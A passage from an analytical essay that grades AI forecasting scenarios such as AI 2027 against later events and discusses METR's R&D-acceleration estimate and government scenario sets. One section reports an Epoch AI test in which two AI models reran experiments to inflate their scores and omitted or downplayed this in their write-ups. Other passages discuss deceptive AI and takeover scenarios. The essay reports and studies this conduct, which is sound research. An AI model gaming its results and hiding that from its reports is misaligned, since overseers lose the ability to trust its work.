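METR then spent eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised if the pace were as low as 1.3 times the earlier one or as high as 3 times. Its main benchmark estimate was 1.9 times, but the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

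In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, five months earlier than in the story. Less than three months before, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance under Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the team's. The team now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. Kokotajlo had previously given only a 50% chance of one before 2029.

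The team's revisions do show that it responds to evidence, because it moved its dates in both directions and published its reasons. A forecaster who always revises in the same direction should have made a bigger change the first time. Many other forecasts were also too slow in 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most.

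But the model failed a test only three months ahead, which is much more worrying than being wrong about 2035. Suppose someone was 80% confident in the model in August and thought such a large speed-up had a 30% chance if the model was wrong. If the speed-up then happened, their confidence in the model should fall to about 35%. The drop should be smaller if METR's estimate might be wrong, and outsiders can't easily check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

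The team's later use of the old model is also questionable. It kept only the simulations that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November, and these gave a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. This is the right way to update if the model is basically sound and only its inputs were uncertain. But if the model itself is wrong, the few remaining simulations may match November by luck and be no guide to 2027. The team could not work out why the model had failed. However, it also used simpler extrapolations, most of which pointed to the second half of 2027.

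Others read the same evidence more cautiously. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thought many people were making revisions they should have made months earlier. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons implied by *AI 2027* were more than 100 times as long as those on the companies' real work. AI may be able to speed up research without doing such long tasks alone, but if so, time horizons were a poor way to predict the speed-up.

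The revisions show that the team noticed new evidence quickly and said what had changed its mind, but also that its model could not reliably predict how fast AI research would be moving three months later.

### What the story can borrow from the models

The models gave readers in 2025 a reason to take automated coding by 2027 seriously, and they let critics see which assumptions the date depended on. They did not show that March 2027 was likely. If a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, that won't prove the original model was sound, because a flawed model can still produce a correct date. The dates are more believable now than they were in early 2026, but mainly because of what happened at AI companies.

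The models provide almost no support for the story's political events. The timelines simulation assumes that no government or company slows AI down, no catastrophe happens and nothing seriously disrupts supply chains. We therefore can't use it to predict whether a committee would vote to stop or whether China would steal a model. The slowdown ending contradicts the first assumption.

Neither simulation includes an AI's goals as an input. A separate supplement discusses them, but Lifland thought the specific goals in the story were probably wrong. A faster doubling time would not make those goals more likely, nor would it make it more likely that Agent-4 would deceive its developers, that they would catch it, or that a replacement would be aligned.

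Speed does affect how much time the characters have. In the story, OpenBrain goes from a superhuman coder to a superintelligent AI researcher in eight months. The takeoff model's 80% interval for reaching the second milestone runs from May 2027 to 2034. With seven years instead of eight months, OpenBrain could examine each system far more carefully, but its rivals would also have longer to catch up, and we can't tell from the model which would matter more.

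## How have AI scenarios fared against events?

Once a scenario's dates begin to pass, readers can compare it with what happened, however good or bad the models behind it were. Graders have checked *What 2026 looks like* for 2022 to 2024, and *AI 2027* for the period since April 2025.

### The story from 2021

*Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025) lists 35 predictions from the older story and grades each one. The last row below adds up the yearly figures, because the post's own totals don't match them.

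| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

Some of the correct predictions are impressive for a scenario written before ChatGPT. Kokotajlo predicted that by 2023 AI would earn enough to repay its training costs within about a year, and that companies would not train substantially bigger models in 2024. He also put the largest training run of 2024 at about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations. The grader marked this correct but cited a model trained with less than a tenth of that amount. A reader then pointed out that Grok-2, at 3 × 10²⁵, was a better example.

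One of the clearest misses was the chip shortage, which Kokotajlo expected to ease in 2024 because the industry would build many new factories. Only seven opened between 2022 and 2024, and none could make the most advanced chips. He has accepted that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared. In reply to the grading, he said he would now put less emphasis on video games, and his prediction of an internet split into political camps might be wrong, since many left-wing users had stayed on Twitter. The grader thought Kokotajlo was generally more accurate about technology than about society, and too cautious about what AI would be able to do.

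Vague wording makes some of these grades doubtful. Kokotajlo predicted that in 2024 the hype would begin to fade and chatbots would gain users more slowly. The grader considered this one of the worst predictions, but a reader called it "completely on the money". Both views are defensible because the story doesn't define hype. The grader also spent only about an hour on all 35 predictions, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after hearing from Lifland, who by then was Kokotajlo's colleague.

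A hit rate also means little unless we know how hard the predictions were. One of the 35, for example, was that in 2022 "the hype is building". The grader therefore rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (people generally knew it already) to 5 (no trend pointed to it). Every clearly wrong prediction was rated at least 3, so Kokotajlo's errors were mostly among his bolder claims.

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has graded 59 of its own predictions and counted 31 (53%) as correct. That is almost the same rate as Kokotajlo's, but the report's predictions were made only a year ahead, while some of his were made three years ahead. However, the report says it mostly predicts unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular takeover bid.

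### The first year of AI 2027

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its newer scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. It used a pace multiplier, the speed of real progress divided by the speed the scenario depicted, so 1 means on schedule. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading companies are worth $500 billion by June, two months later. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months, so its value grew at about a third of the predicted pace.

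| Prediction | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Date of a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading American company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The SWE-bench prediction was further off than the gap between the predicted 85% and the actual 74.5% suggests. The best score was already 72% at the time of the prediction, so AI gained only 2.5 of the 13 predicted points.

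Overall, the team put progress at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. It combined the predictions within each category, such as revenue or computing power, and then combined the categories. Taken individually, the predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule.

Suppose, for example, that seven predictions about computing power are exactly on pace, and eight predictions, two in each of four other categories, are at half pace. The average multiplier across all 15 predictions is (7 × 1 + 8 × 0.5) ÷ 15, or 73%. Averaging the same predictions within each category first, and then across the five categories, gives (1 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ 5, or 60%.

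The team preferred the lower figure because companies' spending on chips is easier to predict than what AI will be able to do with them. That reason is sensible, and the team deserves credit for choosing the method that made its scenario look worse. Still, depending on the method, the same 15 results can produce a headline figure anywhere between about 58% and 84%.

The choice of baseline mattered just as much for time horizons. The horizon at 80% success was growing at 1.04 times the pace in a central run of the original model, a run that has coding automated by March 2027. It was growing at only 0.66 times the pace in the mistaken graph that the team had first published.

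The worst result was for uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up research on AI software. By the team's estimate, uplift was 17% of what the story had predicted. Part of the shortfall arose because the team had lowered its estimate of uplift in early 2025, the starting point for the prediction. This result deserved more attention than a valuation that came four months late, because everything in the second half of the story depends on AI speeding up research.

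At 65% of the story's pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In the story it fills 2027, about 21 to 32 months after publication, and dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 49 months. The team expected the takeoff slightly later than that, because growth in computing power and hiring would probably slow. A pace slower than the story's was unsurprising, since Astral Codex Ten had described the story as faster than about 80% of possible futures.

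The AI Futures Project judged that most of its qualitative predictions were on pace, but some of these were easy to get right. It admitted that its passage on how companies write rules for their models and train the models to follow them was already true when published. Other predictions were hard to grade. One was that companies would update their models "frequently", and a reader complained about not being told how often. Another was that 2025 would bring no incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, unless users had prompted them. Then xAI's chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler, partly because of what users had asked and partly on its own.

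### From behind schedule to ahead of it

By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues thought events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, and used 75% as their working figure. We can't treat the rise from their earlier figure of 65% as a measure of acceleration, because they had dropped some predictions from the comparison. These were the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the inaccurate one for SWE-bench, and the computing predictions for late 2025, which had mostly been accurate.

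The team thought AI 2027's chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", was very accurate, but the next one, "China Wakes Up", was more of a miss. They saw no sign that the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects or made acquiring chips a priority, as it does in that chapter. The chapter was roughly right that Chinese models would be about six months behind the best American ones, but OpenAI and Anthropic had not reached the level of security OpenBrain has in the story. The largest error was in a survey measure of how much the public worries about AI, which had hardly changed.

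The most favourable result is the November estimate that put AI's effect on the speed of progress five months ahead of the scenario. Lifland and colleagues, not METR, made this comparison, using METR's report on Anthropic, so it is only as reliable as that report and their calculation.

METR's main figure, 1.9 times the old pace, comes from a scale that Anthropic uses to combine many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny gives the figure's 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed 80% of the 0.9 increase to AI, or about 0.7, and adding that to the old pace of 1 gives roughly the 1.7 that the team used.

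The 1.7 figure covers all progress, including the part that comes from using more chips. The story's own multipliers, which reach 3 in January 2027, cover only progress from better methods, so the two are not directly comparable. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated that methods would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace.

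Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the report, argued that the researchers themselves must be working faster still. New methods need both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, and the company can't run experiments any faster, then

speed of finding methods = √(speed of labour)

Finding methods two to three times as fast would therefore take four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raised the estimate to perhaps ten times, because the easiest discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times.

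The evidence for the underlying estimate is mixed. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. The lower estimate of 1.4, which includes other companies' models, would mean that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of only 1.3. METR suggested that the two estimates might differ because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do.

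METR had good access. It interviewed about 15 employees, studied internal data, and took no payment from Anthropic. It also saw stronger evidence than it could publish, but said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic itself had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 about six weeks earlier. Mowshowitz adds that someone who saw only public models could have explained the data as a single jump, but the scores of unreleased models make that harder to believe.

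### A test that AI failed

A month before METR's report, Epoch AI published a less flattering result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether AI can invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. In the researchers' method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI gave 3,000 hours of chip time each to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5. Neither model had internet access or had seen the researchers' paper.

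On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its method also slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of time and excluded improvements that didn't count. Fable 5's method did not help.

Both models had rerun nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. The records of their reasoning show they knew this would inflate their results. Fable 5's write-up barely mentioned the reruns, and Sol's left them out. This resembles Agent-1's behavior in *AI 2027*, where it sometimes hides evidence that it has failed at a task. However, Owen and Bye couldn't tell how much of the real models' behavior was cheating and how much was confusion.

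The test is easier to check than METR's estimate, but it covers only one invention. The two results are compatible if AI mostly helps by writing code and running experiments for people who supply the ideas. OpenBrain also uses AI this way at this point in the story, and AI doesn't become a superhuman researcher until August 2027, so the failure doesn't count against the scenario.

But two newer models also failed to match the human method, even though they had probably seen the paper in training. That result is harder to reconcile with a tenfold speed-up in researchers' work. Anthropic's staff do have stronger models that the public can't use, which may explain some of the difference.

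### Graders outside the team

People with no connection to the AI Futures Project have also graded the scenario, generally more favorably. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) concluded that events were running about a month behind it, and that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September. The SWE-bench prediction had not, since the best score was still below 85% at the end of the year. Even a one-month delay is significant, because August was only four months after publication, and taking five months instead of four means progress at 0.8 times the predicted pace.

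*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), posted on LessWrong in April, covers 53 predictions. Its author uses AI agents to collect evidence and personally approves every status change.

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The author's headline score is 51%, with 27 of the 53 predictions confirmed, ahead or on track. Excluding predictions that nobody can test yet raises the score to 61%, and also excluding the "emerging" ones raises it to 87%. The score therefore depends heavily on how one counts predictions that have no clear result.

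According to the tracker, risks have arrived sooner than the general abilities that were supposed to produce them. In the story, Agent-2 becomes a dangerous hacker in early 2027. By April 2026, Anthropic had reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown security flaws on its own, although most of the story's predictions about AI's abilities were running late. The tracker's author also thought tensions between AI companies and the Pentagon had come early. A single pace multiplier can hide these differences. A world moving at 75% of the story's speed overall might have less time to prepare for some dangers than the story allows.

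The outside grades are not fully independent of the team's own. The tracker's author checks its statuses against references that include the AI Futures Project's grading, and also hopes to create a sense of urgency.

### Did other forecasters do better?

Around the start of 2025, a survey by the group AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast the end of that year. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

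| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

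The scenario was further off on SWE-bench, because it predicted a score of 85% six months earlier. It was much closer on revenue, although it predicted only one company's revenue and was written a few months later. Both forecasts overestimated how much public worry about AI would grow.

Forecasts for 2026 have mostly been too low. Todd found that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of the year, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. He himself forecast that AI would score about 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% by 2030, but it had reached 94% by September 2026. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, but OpenAI published an AI's solution to one in September 2026.

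*AI 2027* compares well with these other forecasts. Even its revenue forecast was too low, though. It predicted $38 billion for the leading company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year. Todd calls the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts, but his evidence for its overall pace is its own team's estimate that events have moved at 70–90% of the predicted speed. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd thinks a good rule would have been to assume that whatever they expected in six months would take six to 18.

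Other bold forecasts have had mixed results. *Situational Awareness* (2026) is a scorecard for a 2024 essay of the same name that predicted AGI by 2027. It counts three major predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one as wrong, which was that openly available models would fade away. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a forecast that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, by the end of 2025. The best score it found was 37.2%.

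### How much does a hit prove?

A successful prediction supports a view only if rival views made that success less likely. Suppose a reader gives a 30% chance to the view that AI progress will be about as fast as in *AI 2027*, and a 70% chance to a slower rival. The fast view gives some prediction an 80% chance of coming true, and the rival gives it 60%. If it comes true, the probability of the fast view becomes

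(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.24 ÷ 0.66 = 36%

If the prediction fails, the probability drops to 18%, so a miss matters more than a hit. The effect depends on how much the two views disagree:

| Kind of prediction | Chance on fast view | Chance on rival | Fast view after a hit | Fast view after a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both views expect it equally | 95% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| A continued trend | 80% | 60% | 36% | 18% |
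| A surprise on either view, but more so on the rival | 30% | 5% | 72% | 24% |

Most of the scenario's early predictions belong in the first two rows. Five correct predictions like the one in the second row would raise the probability of the fast view to 64% if they were independent, but they aren't. Revenue, valuations and spending on chips all rise when investors are enthusiastic about AI, so getting all three right is only slightly stronger evidence than getting one right.

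The AI Digest survey supports this. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast the year about as well as people who expected it later. If both groups predict next year's scores equally well, those scores are weak evidence about which group is right about 2030.

METR's estimate is closer to the third row of the table, because many people who expected slower progress did not expect AI to be speeding up research so much by 2026. It should change readers' views more than the revenue figures do, but less than the table suggests, because the true speed-up might be much smaller. It is also only partly a success for the team, because it puts the speed-up five months earlier than they predicted, which was very unlikely under their latest model.

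A forecast may be well known only because it turned out to be right. If 100 people each had an independent 5% chance of matching the record of *What 2026 looks like* by luck, there would be a 99% chance that at least one of them did, and we would now be discussing that person's forecast. This objection is much weaker for *AI 2027*, which was famous before anyone could check it. Luck is also a less convincing explanation because the two scenarios share a lead author and both have done fairly well.

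### Early chapters and late ones

A good record on the early chapters should slightly raise a reader's estimate for the ending, but only by making fast progress more likely. Suppose the reader's 30% for the fast view consists of 10% for fast progress that ends in a takeover and 20% for fast progress that doesn't. Both versions give the continued trend an 80% chance, so a hit can't favour one over the other:

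| View | Before the hit | After the hit |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress and takeover | 10% | 12% |
| Fast progress, no takeover | 20% | 24% |
| Slower progress, no takeover | 70% | 64% |

The overall chance of takeover rises slightly, but the chance of takeover given fast progress is still one in three. Even a hundred more correct predictions about revenue and benchmarks wouldn't change that. Only events that are more likely under one of the two fast views than the other could change it, such as a model keeping a hidden goal for months, or a company continuing to use a system that it had caught plotting.

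The early chapters of AI 2027 mainly extend existing trends, while the later ones depend on what governments, companies and the public do, which scenarios have predicted less accurately. Kokotajlo's 2021 story was less accurate about society than about technology. Contrary to AI 2027, China has not merged its AI projects, the public is less worried, and the race between American companies is closer. The early security problems that the tracker found support the scenario, but they came from models that people had asked to find flaws or trained to write code. They aren't evidence that an AI will deceive its developers in pursuit of a goal of its own. Nobody can test that prediction directly until a system like Agent-4 exists, which the scenario dates to September 2027.

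## What can a scenario do if it is not a forecast?

Some scenarios contain no predictions, so we can't judge them by counting how many came true. Governments mostly write them in sets, to prepare for several futures. Others write a single scenario to find out whether a plan would work.

### From 32 futures to five

In 2023 the UK's Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, wrote five scenarios for AI in 2030. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) starts from five "critical uncertainties", factors that are very important but hard to predict: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate.

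The team gave each of the five uncertainties two extreme outcomes, which can combine in 32 ways. It then compared each outcome with every other and dropped the combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative, and the team wrote a narrative for each.

Comparing outcomes in pairs saves work, but a single judgement can rule out many futures. Suppose the team decides that very capable AI and very low use can't occur together. The other three uncertainties can still combine in eight ways, so this decision removes eight of the 32 futures, or a quarter. Four such decisions can cut the 32 to 13. If one of them is wrong, someone who reads only the five narratives won't notice that futures were removed by mistake.

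GO-Science also left out some plausible futures on purpose. It wrote the scenarios so that officials could test their own policies against them, not to forecast what will happen, so none includes new UK policy and none is mostly pleasant. GO-Science admitted that a government that does nothing until 2030 is implausible.

GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June, updates the set. It has six uncertainties, because the office decided that how widely people use AI and how many jobs it displaces should be separate questions. The five new scenarios fall into three groups according to how fast AI improves:

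| AI progress by 2030 | Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slows: AI beats humans at a minority of cognitive tasks | Slow Burn | Few organisations adopt AI, and security measures contain most harms |
| Slows | Open Frontier | Many adopt it, job losses are considerable, and security measures struggle |
| Continues: AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks | Augmented Growth | Humans stay involved in most tasks, and the economy booms |
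| Continues | Transformation Economy | AI pushes humans out of most tasks, and the profits mostly go abroad |
| Takes off: AI beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Take-Off | Countries race, neglect safety, and face severe risks from misaligned AI |

GO-Science gives no likelihoods for the five scenarios. It says they are not mutually exclusive, because the real future will mix elements of all of them and could move from one to another.

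### Another five, with ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used a similar method with more variables in *Advanced AI Possible Futures*. Its five scenarios, each with two endings, are called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates or several compete.

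CFG began with 25 factors and kept nine, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster and whether at least 20 countries and regions sign a binding safety agreement. It treated each as a yes-or-no question, which gives 2⁹, or 512, combinations. It discarded combinations it thought inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten stories. Twenty outside experts then commented on drafts.

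CFG published its reasons for discarding combinations, so readers can check them. It ruled out a US–China arms race without automated AI research, reasoning that governments would not otherwise make AI a national security priority. That seems too confident, because governments often compete over unproven technologies.

Another of CFG's exclusions doesn't quite follow from its own definitions. Unless there is an international agreement, CFG rules out futures in which one developer leads all others by at least a year but the best American developer leads the best Chinese one by less than a year. Both conditions would hold if the leading developer were Chinese, so the rule removes a future that policymakers in Washington or Brussels might want to consider.

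CFG also left out futures in which powerful AI models are free to download but nobody misuses them on a large scale. It considered these futures less relevant to policy, though not unlikely. That is reasonable for a planning exercise, but it means the set of scenarios is not evidence that open models usually lead to disaster.

### What does a set add?

A set of scenarios can show that a plan depends on one particular future. A government department might plan to tax AI companies' profits to support people who lose their jobs. This could work if those profits stay in Britain, but in the Transformation Economy scenario they mostly go abroad. The department can notice this problem, and start asking what else it could tax, without knowing how likely the scenario is.

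Comparing scenarios within a set can also correct a simple belief. AI progress slows in both Slow Burn and Open Frontier, but only Slow Burn is fairly calm. An official who assumed that slower progress would prevent most risks has a reason to reconsider. CFG's paired endings also allow such comparisons, since they share their early years until an event separates them. This draws attention to what might cause the different outcomes.

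Reading several scenarios should also make people less attached to any one of them, though it can make them all seem more likely, as it did for Tetlock's experts. A set of scenarios covers fewer possibilities than it seems to if its authors share assumptions. CFG's outside experts included Kokotajlo and Lifland, and CFG cited the British scenarios as support for its choice of method. So if the British and European sets both include a takeoff, we shouldn't count that as two independent opinions.

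### What does silence about likelihood cost?

Sometimes a choice doesn't require probabilities. In 2024 GO-Science identified some "low regret" policies, such as teaching people to use AI safely, which would help in all its scenarios. But a department with a limited budget often has to choose between policies that suit different futures. Suppose it can afford only one of these two programmes, with invented values:

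| Programme | Net benefit without a takeoff | Net benefit with a takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining workers | £2 billion | £0 |
| Preparing to shut down dangerous AI | −£1 billion | £20 billion |

If p is the probability of a takeoff, the programmes are equally good on average when

2 × (1 − p) = 20p − (1 − p)

which gives p = 3/23, or about 13%. The department doesn't need an exact probability, but it does need to know whether a takeoff is more or less likely than 13%. GO-Science's report doesn't help with that.

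Officials may then supply a probability without noticing. One of the five scenarios is a takeoff, so an official who gives them equal weight treats a takeoff as 20% likely and prepares for a shutdown. If GO-Science had written ten scenarios, still with only one takeoff, the same official would treat a takeoff as 10% likely and choose retraining instead, only because there were more scenarios.

Climate scientists had a similar dispute in 2001. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had just published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions, deliberately without probabilities. The climatologist Stephen Schneider argued that policymakers needed probabilities, and that if experts didn't estimate them, people who knew less would. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on choices people have not yet made. They thought expert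 probabilities would be spurious because scientists can't measure how often such choices occur.

Later events supported Schneider's worry. A scenario called RCP8.5 described very high emissions, with coal use growing about fivefold by 2100. It was meant to explore a high-risk future, but many researchers presented it as "business as usual", in effect assigning it a probability that was too high. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued that this was misleading because such high emissions had become increasingly implausible, and they called for scenarios to come with likelihoods.

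GO-Science defends leaving out probabilities by saying that calculating them can't resolve deep uncertainty, where even the range of outcomes is unknown. That's true, but a probability can describe uncertainty without resolving it. The report also makes some judgements about likelihood when it says that AI will "likely" act more autonomously by 2030 and that a few companies are expected to keep dominating the most advanced AI.

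Grübler and Nakicenovic's objection is stronger for political events than for technical ones. GO-Science could reasonably decline to estimate how likely countries are to cooperate, but still say how likely AI progress is to slow, continue or take off if the UK adopts no new policy. The probabilities of these three levels of progress in a given year would have to add up to 100% if the levels cover every possibility, unlike the probabilities of the five narratives, which overlap. Even a wide range such as 10–40% would be useful, because the department could see from it that the choice between its two programmes is close. If GO-Science can't give even a wide range, it could at least use Betz's grades and say which developments someone has shown to be possible.

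### Stories that begin with "if"

A single story can also be useful without a probability if it starts from an explicit assumption. Climate scientists call some of these stories storylines. Theodore Shepherd and colleagues described them in 2018 as physically consistent accounts of past events, or of plausible future ones, with no probability attached. Researchers can re-simulate a storm that flooded a city, this time with warmer air and a warmer sea. If the simulated storm brings 10% more rain, the city knows how much more water its drains would have to carry.

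The simulation doesn't show how often such storms will come. They might bring more rain but become half as common. The lower frequency would matter a lot to an insurer, but less to a hospital that has to withstand even one storm.

An author might write an AI storyline in which a rival has stolen a leading model, to work out what the company should do that week. The author has to guess how a board or a president would react to the theft, while a climate storyline can rely on physics for much of what a storm does in warmer air. The AI storyline therefore needs more checking, even when both leave out the probability.

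### Using a story to test a plan

"Scenario scrutiny", a method promoted by the AI Futures Project, tests a policy by writing a scenario in which somebody adopts it. The group argues that if nobody can write a plausible scenario in which the policy solves the hard problems, that counts strongly against the policy, but that having such a scenario isn't enough to recommend it. The group compares this to a builder's bid. A client should reject a bid that comes without a blueprint and cost estimates, but including them doesn't mean the builder should get the job.

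The writer keeps asking what happens next and whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor is already doing what best serves its interests, given its constraints and what everyone else is doing. If China would gain by secretly breaking a treaty in the story, the writer has to let China try or explain why it doesn't.

The group gives examples of plans that have this problem. Retraining programmes have helped workers displaced by earlier machines, but a general AI might soon be able to do the new jobs too. A plan to beat China to AGI leaves open what the United States would do with a one-year lead. A law that makes AI companies liable for harm may prevent some reckless product launches, but it does little to help OpenBrain's committee decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

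The liability example depends on which danger the policy is meant to address. If the main danger is criminals misusing AI, courts will still be able to award damages, and liability may help. The group accepts this and says its method suits grand plans better than modest ones. For a modest policy, it suggests imagining a future in which the policy makes a difference, then asking how likely that future is and how much the writer had to contrive the story to reach it.

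The verification problem that the group found while drafting *Plan A* is a better example of the method's usefulness. Inspectors would need equipment that doesn't exist, and a one-line call for a treaty wouldn't reveal this because it has no dates. In the finished scenario, the United States and China make their deal in 2029, and Astral Codex Ten reports that the monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready. Somebody therefore has to start work by about 2028, before either government has agreed to anything. This changed what the group wanted policymakers to do now.

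### A recommendation with predictions inside

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* applies this method to the group's own plan. In the story, AI dominates the 2028 American election. The next year, the United States proposes a deal to China, and China accepts. Both countries declare their AI chips, admit each other's inspectors and pause training new models. Research resumes in 2030 under rules that slow it, make nearly all of it public and let companies in many countries catch up.

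The deal also has to account for the possibility that one side abandons it. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes China building data centres in Canada and the United States building them in Mongolia, so that each country could destroy or seize the other's data centres without attacking its territory. In the scenario, AI matches the top human experts in 2035 and progress pauses at that level. The countries allow a careful move towards superintelligence in 2040, ten years later than it would have arrived without the deal.

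The AI Futures Project recommends that governments adopt the plan and predicts what would happen if they did, including economic growth of about 50% in 2032. If the two countries never make the deal, ordinary growth in 2032 won't show that this prediction was wrong. According to Hamamoto, five of the plan's authors gave it a 3–15% chance of happening, so we will probably never find out whether its later predictions were accurate.

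Some details are included for the story, not as recommendations or predictions. Scott Alexander says that the scenario has superintelligence follow soon after 2040 "just for narrative flow", and that if the AIs of that time wanted until 2100 to make it safe, people should wait. Richard Ngo, who helped to critique the scenario before publication, complained that readers can't easily tell which parts the authors want to happen and which they included for realism. He proposed removing the dates after the deal. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, disagreed because he thought a story without dates would be harder to take seriously. The authors could satisfy both by labelling each date in the text as a goal, an estimate or a convenience. So far they have done something like this only in a supplement.

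### Could an author make any plan succeed?

The argument for scenario scrutiny assumes that it is hard to write a success story for a bad plan. But a motivated author can usually write one in which rivals back down, a breakthrough arrives in time, and voters stay patient. A friendly reader may accept the story because they want the plan to work too.

Suppose supporters can write a plausible success story for 95% of good plans and 80% of bad ones. If a reader thought a plan was 50% likely to be good, a success story should raise that only to 54%. Now suppose hostile critics examine the story, and 80% of good plans survive but only 20% of bad ones. Surviving should then raise the reader's estimate from 50% to 80%. In this example, almost all the evidence for the plan comes from surviving criticism, rather than from having a success story.

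*AI 2040* had critics, including some whom the group paid, but Alexander explains that America makes only good choices in the story, while other countries act on their own incentives and try to cheat when it suits them. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that the scenario assumes the government does what the authors recommend. That assumption is fair for asking whether the plan would work if America carried it out well. But the story doesn't test whether America would keep making good choices for over a decade, through several elections, as the plan requires.

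Failing to write a plausible story can also mislead, because the writer may lack imagination. In 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required large cuts in the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Electronics companies used one of them to clean circuit boards and had no obvious replacement. Someone writing a scenario then might have struggled to explain how the industry would cope. But the treaty gave companies a reason to look for alternatives, and within a few years they were using water, a solvent made from orange peel, or methods that didn't need cleaning at all. When a writer gets stuck, a useful question is whether the policy itself would make people search for a way out, though a plan to control superintelligence may not allow years of searching.

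The equilibrium test is also weak because governments don't always pursue their interests. One commenter on the group's post cited incoherent American export controls, and argued that a public insult from Xi Jinping could change American policy without changing either country's incentives. The group had already conceded that actors can be ignorant or fail to coordinate, and asked writers to explain any action that goes against an actor's interests. Such explanations make the story clearer, but a good plan also has to work when leaders act from pride or anger for no stated reason.

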